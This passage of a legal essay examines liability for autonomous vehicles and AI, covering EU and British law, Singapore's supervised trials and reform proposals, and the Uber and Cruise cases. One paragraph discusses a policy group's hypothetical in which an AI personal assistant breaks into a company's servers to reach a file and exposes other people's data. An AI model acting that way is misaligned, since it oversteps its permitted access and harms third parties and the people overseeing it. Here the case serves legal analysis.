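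In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In some circumstances it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did or failed to do. Its main advantage was that it would have covered businesses that use AI as well as those that produce it, so the man could have relied on it against the taxi operator. He would generally still have had to establish the fault itself. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and national law still governs fault claims in the EU.

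Britain chose the approach in the last row when it passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Goudkamp calls by far the most significant British development on civil liability for automated vehicles. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely without a human monitoring them, so a car like McGee's would not qualify.

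This is the best of the four options for the man with the mirror, because he does not have to choose between three companies or wait for them to finish blaming one another. But the insurer must now prove that the manufacturer or developer was at fault or supplied a defective product. An insurer is better placed to do this, since it can hire experts and compare many crashes. If it fails, the people who own or operate the vehicles bear the cost through their premiums, and the company that trained the software pays nothing for its mistake. That is a reason to combine insurance with stricter liability for manufacturers. Goudkamp's *Automated vehicle liability and AI* criticises the British legislation for giving alternatives too little consideration.

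### Singapore's caution

Singapore has not adopted any of these reforms. It has no general product liability law like the EU's or Britain's, and Chambers reports that as of May 2026 its courts had not decided a damages claim over AI that failed to perform as expected. Predictions by Amirthalingam, Chan, Lim and others about how such claims would fare there are therefore untested.

SAL's *Civil Liability for Accidents Involving Autonomous Cars* (2020), a short guide to the Academy's report, presents a no-fault fund as the alternative to negligence and product liability. Victims would only have to show that the accident harmed them, and the fund could seek to recover the money from the responsible party later. The guide describes this as simple and good for public confidence, but raises the questions of who would pay into the fund and how manufacturers would still have a reason to make their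 cars safer. The fund is a rival to the three authors' proposal, and the questions about it are also a fair objection to that proposal. A strict liability law that still requires a defect may leave victims with much the same problem of proof, and if lawmakers drop that requirement, they have to decide how to share the cost.

IMDA's group was more confident about ordinary law. It considered a hypothetical case in which a user asks an AI personal assistant to book a place in a class. When the assistant cannot reach a file with the user's details, it breaks into the servers of the company that stores it and exposes other people's data. Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many such cases, with some adaptation.

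Their best argument concerns foreseeability. Negligence law requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A developer does not escape liability for a broken hip just because nobody predicted the mirror's role, since everyone knows that a driving system may fail to detect a person. The argument works well for cars, which mostly cause familiar kinds of injury, but it does not help with breach. The group acknowledged that claimants would face serious practical difficulties and that harm could occur even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

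The group was divided on strict liability. IMDA does not attribute opinions to individual members, so Lim's own position in the discussions is unknown. Supporters said strict liability would spare victims a complicated argument about who did what. Under one version, a single company would pay first and could then collect contributions from the others, much as a British insurer can. Members also discussed presumptions and record-keeping duties as milder options. In May 2026, the Ministry of Transport opened a consultation on autonomous vehicles that covers compensation and insurance, so cars may get their own rules before AI in general does.

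### Would strict liability slow useful innovation?

Critics of strict liability worry that companies will keep useful products off the market if they have to pay for harm they could not prevent. Some members of IMDA's group feared open-ended liability for harm that spreads unpredictably. They also thought strict liability would treat a company that invested in testing the same as one that did not, and that users might become careless if somebody else always paid. The three attorneys general in the Tesla appeal make the related argument that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society.

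The argument about punitive damages has little to do with strict liability. Punitive damages, which made up more than 80% of the Benavides award, require blameworthy conduct. A legislature could make manufacturers strictly liable for compensation and exclude punitive damages.

Under strict liability, a company that tests carefully would pay the same for each crash as a careless one, but it should have fewer crashes. Strict liability can also reward precautions that a court would never hear about. For example, if no claimant could prove that a developer's training data was inadequate, collecting better data would save the developer nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it would reduce the number of injuries the developer has to pay for.

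Strict liability need not be prohibitively expensive for the maker of a safe vehicle. Suppose that each injury crash costs $100,000 in compensation. At the rate Waymo reported, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a company that paid for every crash would spend about 7 cents a mile. At the estimated human rate of 3.77, it would spend about 38 cents. The comparison is a little unfair, because human drivers and their insurers do not pay for every crash. If a pedestrian runs out from behind a bus, a careful human driver may owe nothing, while a strictly liable manufacturer might have to pay. A law could reduce the damages when the pedestrian was careless, as the British Act does, but some extra cost would remain and could delay the replacement of human drivers by safer machines.

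The objection is stronger for general-purpose AI agents. A car crash usually injures a few people in one place, and insurers have long experience of pricing that risk. An agent that breaks into a server may harm thousands of strangers in ways that its developer, the business using it and their insurers struggle to estimate. IMDA's group discussed compromises that would limit strict liability to particular high-risk uses or cap the amount a company could owe. Autonomous vehicles would fit easily within such a limited rule, especially since Singapore already requires any that use its roads to have a data recorder and either insurance or security in its place.

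## Regulation before harm, and criminal responsibility after it

Liability rules, even strict ones, apply only once somebody is hurt. A regulator can require precautions before a vehicle reaches the road, and Lim has argued since 2018 that regulators should do so.

### The duties Lim would impose

Lim calls for regulation of both semi-autonomous vehicles, which a human must supervise, and fully autonomous ones. It is less clear what she thinks regulators should require, because Seng reports her call without listing specific duties and the publisher's description mentions only "appropriate regulatory approaches".

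Lim's chapter on ethics is about the German committee's ethical guidelines. Whether anyone could enforce them depends on how the car is programmed. One guideline forbids a car to choose between potential victims by age or sex when a crash is unavoidable. A programmer who writes explicit rules can comply by leaving age and sex out of them. In a learned system nobody writes such rules, so a regulator would have to test how the car behaves.

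Lim's later chapter, "Regulatory Compliance", gives more specific advice for companies. According to NTU, it urges businesses that adopt or deploy AI to document their datasets, refine how they use AI, test for bias and have senior managers and the board oversee it. Most of that work would come before release. Lim also wants governments to move from voluntary principles to binding law. Research Features reports that she expects lawmakers to write rules for individual industries, particularly high-risk ones, and to generalise from them later. She adds that regulators will need help from people trained in both computer science and law.

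These duties might require a developer of driving software to record where its pictures of pedestrians came from, who labelled them and how often the software fails to detect people in wheelchairs. An inspector could read the records before the car went on sale, and an injured person's expert could use them after a crash.

If a court cannot tell how much training data is enough, a regulator may not be able to either. NTU acknowledges in its summary of the chapter that checking this may be extremely difficult. But a regulator, unlike a claimant, can put every company's cars through the same tests, refuse permission until the results are good enough, and change the tests as the technology improves. Lim's case for regulation is therefore stronger if regulators test how vehicles perform than if they mainly inspect data.

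### Singapore's supervised trials

The argument for lighter regulation is that detailed rules written too early may suit the wrong technology or drive developers elsewhere, whereas trials let a regulator learn first. At about the time of Lim's book, Araz Taeihagh and Hazel Lim, in *Governing autonomous vehicles*, found that most governments had avoided strict measures in order to promote development. (Hazel Lim is a different researcher.)

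Singapore has relied on trials under special rules since 2017. Anyone who wants to test or use an autonomous vehicle on the road needs permission from the Land Transport Authority (LTA), which can restrict the area, require a driver on board to monitor the vehicle and take over, and change the conditions later. Parliament has left most of the detail to LTA, which gives the regulator a lot of control over each trial. Arizona supervised Uber much less closely, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death.

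Two events in Punggol, a residential district, show how the Singapore system works. On 17 January 2026 a vehicle that the transport company ComfortDelGro was testing there hit a road divider. LTA (2026) concluded that the vehicle had detected an object that was not on the road and had correctly moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety officer saw no obvious reason for the manoeuvre and took over. A simulation indicated that the vehicle would probably have completed the manoeuvre safely without the intervention. In the Ministry of Transport's *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (2026), Jeffrey Siow, then acting transport minister, said the incident showed the importance of a familiarisation phase, in which vehicles adapt to local conditions and safety officers get used to how the vehicles behave.

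*AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026) describes a video of the other, more alarming event. A vehicle run by the ride-hailing company Grab turned left at a green light without stopping before the crossing, and a woman pulled a girl out of its way. While it investigated, LTA told Grab to narrow its testing. The regulator could do this even though a near miss gives nobody a negligence claim. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) found that parents of young children were particularly worried, though residents were open to the trials continuing.

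LTA published its first quarterly safety report on 4 December 2026. Between January and September, 30 vehicles travelled 189,300 km and provided 35,600 passenger rides, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). The report covers seven incidents, three in the third quarter and four between 1 October and 3 December. LTA found the autonomous vehicles not at fault in two of them and is reviewing the other five with the operators. Charlotte Lim (2026), in *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report*, says the authorities considered two of the seven to be breaches of traffic rules. None of the seven incidents caused injury or death.

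Wong (2026), in *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, reports zero accidents for the nine months. That must depend on how "accident" is defined, because the collision with the divider was in January. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety over such a short distance. At the rate Waymo estimated for human drivers in American cities, people would be expected to have about 0.44 injury crashes over 189,300 km, with roughly a 64% chance of none. Dividing the seven incidents by the distance would not give a valid rate, because four of them happened after the mileage count ended.

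The trials have not settled what standard a vehicle must meet. In the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026), the member of parliament Alex Yeo asked whether LTA's two-stage readiness assessment includes specific, quantifiable safety measures. Yeo also asked whether Singapore would strengthen TR 68, its provisional technical standard, or adopt a formal standard for AI decisions before commercial services began. Lim raised similar questions about software in 2018. A fuller law may resolve them. Berita Harian's *Pemerintah sasar perkenal undang-undang kenderaan berautonomi pada 2027* (2026) quotes Baey Yam Keng, the minister of state for transport, as saying the government aims to introduce legislation on autonomous vehicles in 2027.

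### Why criminal fault is harder to prove

Lim has said almost nothing about whom the state should punish when a vehicle kills someone. Seng regretted that Lim's 2018 book did not discuss criminal liability, and thought the issue had to be settled before the public would accept these vehicles. In her later work, Lim comes closest to the subject in her chapter on regulation. According to Research Features, the chapter lists criminal law among the areas the European Union is reviewing because of AI, since people can fall victim to illegal and deceptive practices. This remark concerns crimes committed with AI, such as fraud, rather than road deaths.

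A prosecutor must meet a higher standard of proof than a civil claimant and may also have to prove greater fault. A homicide charge often requires proof of a serious departure from reasonable care, rather than ordinary carelessness.

Deliberate harm causes few difficulties, because a person who programs a car to run someone down is using it as a weapon. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, focus on unintended harm and start with foresight. A driver who sets off with defective brakes can foresee what may happen, but the owner of an autonomous vehicle that briefly malfunctions because of a reflection off a rooftop probably could not have foreseen that.

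The owner knows that something might go wrong, but so does everyone who uses a machine. If that general awareness were enough for guilt, any mechanical failure could make the machine's user a criminal. The law might instead require the owner to have foreseen a type of harm, such as hitting a pedestrian, or even the particular accident. The more specific the requirement, the more an owner gains by learning as little as possible about the car. Giannini and Kwik cite the lawyer Rebecca Williams, who warned of this incentive in evidence to a House of Lords committee.

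Requiring a human to supervise the vehicle means there is always a person to hold responsible, but Giannini and Kwik object that people are poor at passive monitoring and may need several seconds to regain their bearings after taking over. If a collision is two seconds away, the supervisor may be legally in charge without having control in practice. Even an attentive supervisor may make matters worse by intervening, as the safety officer apparently did in the January crash in Punggol.

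Prosecuting the developer raises the problem of "many hands", where responsibility in a large organisation is spread over many people. Giannini and Kwik imagine a crash that results from mislabelled data, a programmer's oversight, lax quality control, a faulty sensor and a board eager for quick profits. Each person may have contributed too little to foresee a death months later. In a civil case, the claimant can often sue the company for all of their mistakes together. But many criminal systems require proof against an individual, or against someone senior enough that the court treats their state of mind as the company's.

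### Proposals in Singapore, France and Britain

The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) makes the same division between intended and unintended harm. Its Law Reform Committee thought existing criminal law could generally deal with intended harm, perhaps with some extension. It was less confident about unintended harm, especially where the human user was not negligent or the system had no human user. In those cases, regulatory sanctions might promote safety better, with less risk of discouraging innovation. LTA's order to Grab, a mild regulatory measure, took effect without anyone having to prove a guilty mind.

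Where punishment does seem appropriate, the SAL Law Reform Committee discussed three models without choosing one:

- **Legal personality for the system.** Companies are already legal persons and can commit crimes, so a legislature could give AI systems the same status. But a court cannot imprison software, and a fine would have to come from its owner.
- **Offences aimed at creating risk.** In 2018 a committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code outlined two possible offences for people who develop or operate computer programs. They would concentrate on the risk a person created when making or running the program.
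- **Safety duties.** The law could require a named organisation to take all reasonable measures to keep the system safe, as workplace safety law does for employers.

The last of these deals best with the problem of many hands, because the prosecutor would only have to show that the company had left out a reasonable precaution, without finding the engineer who should have foreseen the crash. Singapore's workplace safety law goes further and makes the defendant prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A similar rule for vehicles would also give companies less reason to remain ignorant, because a company that had not tested its software would struggle to prove that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

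Giannini and Kwik compare these general proposals with French and British rules written specifically for driving. Under a French ordinance of 2021, the driver is not criminally responsible for how the car drives while an approved automated system is in control. The driver becomes responsible again if the system signals them to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed. If a person dies or is injured while the system is driving, the manufacturer can be guilty, but only if the prosecutor proves that it was at fault.

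Britain adopted a similar protection in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, after Giannini and Kwik had examined the proposals behind it. The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for the person who could take over the driving. While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, this person is generally not criminally liable for how it drives, so they would not be guilty of dangerous driving if it ran a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and they lose the protection if they ignore a request to take over and the time for responding runs out. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

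Under the Act, the company behind the vehicle has continuing safety obligations, which a regulator can enforce with fines or by suspending authorisation, but it does not become liable for every driving offence. It can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information, with heavier penalties if this is connected to a death or serious injury. These offences avoid much of the difficulty with opaque software because a prosecutor can compare what the company knew with what it told the regulator. American prosecutors used a comparable law against Cruise after its 2023 accident in San Francisco. The following year, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the accident and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, without prosecutors having to prove a crime in the design of its software.

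Giannini and Kwik favour clear boundaries between liability and immunity, but they find that the models take too little account of biased training data and treat the producer as a single person. They recommend training and licensing for users. They also want researchers to test takeover requests on real people, so that legal rules are not based on response times that most drivers cannot meet.

### The Uber prosecution

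Arizona had no such rules in 2018. The case went first to prosecutors in Yavapai County, because the local office in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Polk did not explain the decision in detail, but recommended further expert analysis of what the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, should have been able to see. In August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

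Arizona law allows prosecutors to charge companies, so Uber had no immunity. Polk's reasons can only be inferred, but the evidence against Vasquez was certainly simpler, because a camera had recorded the driver looking down. Uber's responsibility was spread over decisions about braking, software and staffing, which different people may have made for defensible reasons. Polk also decided before November 2019, when the NTSB published its final report, which criticized Uber's safety management.

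Even the case against Vasquez was open to dispute. Defence lawyers said that Vasquez had only been listening to the television show and had looked down at a second phone to read work messages. They could also point out that Uber had left one person alone to watch a car that rarely needed help. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Endangerment requires recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it, whereas negligent homicide covers a person who failed to notice the risk. But endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty to this offence, no trial court decided how much of the blame for Herzberg's death belonged to Vasquez and how much to Uber.

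The British shield would not have changed this outcome, because it covers authorised vehicles that can drive themselves safely, and Uber's car was a prototype that depended on its safety driver. A duty modelled on workplace safety law might have changed it. A prosecutor could have asked, without having to explain the software, whether Uber took all reasonable measures when it halved the crew of each car and seldom checked the recordings of its drivers.

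### Lim's doubts in a criminal court

Lim has not addressed whether her reasons for doubting fault-based civil claims also apply to criminal cases, so any answer is an inference. Some of them apply with more force. If nobody can say how much training data a careful developer would use, a prosecutor will find it very hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a developer fell far below that level. An unexplained error in a neural network also leaves doubt about which decision caused a death.

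Secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle in criminal cases. Police can obtain search warrants and the state can pay for experts, so a prosecutor may get hold of code and internal messages that an injured person could not afford to pursue. Lim's doubts also have little bearing on a case like the one against Vasquez, which depended on what a person did in the driver's seat.

The larger difference is in the remedy. Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim can suggest strict liability because a manufacturer that pays compensation without being at fault can pass the cost on through its prices. A prison sentence cannot be passed on, and Giannini and Kwik regard punishment without personal fault as contrary to natural justice. So if Lim's account of the software is right, it supports specific safety duties for companies more than it supports wider homicide offences. Records of training data and tests, like those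 she recommends, would give a prosecutor something definite to check. A company that had falsified them could be guilty even if nobody found out why its car failed to stop.
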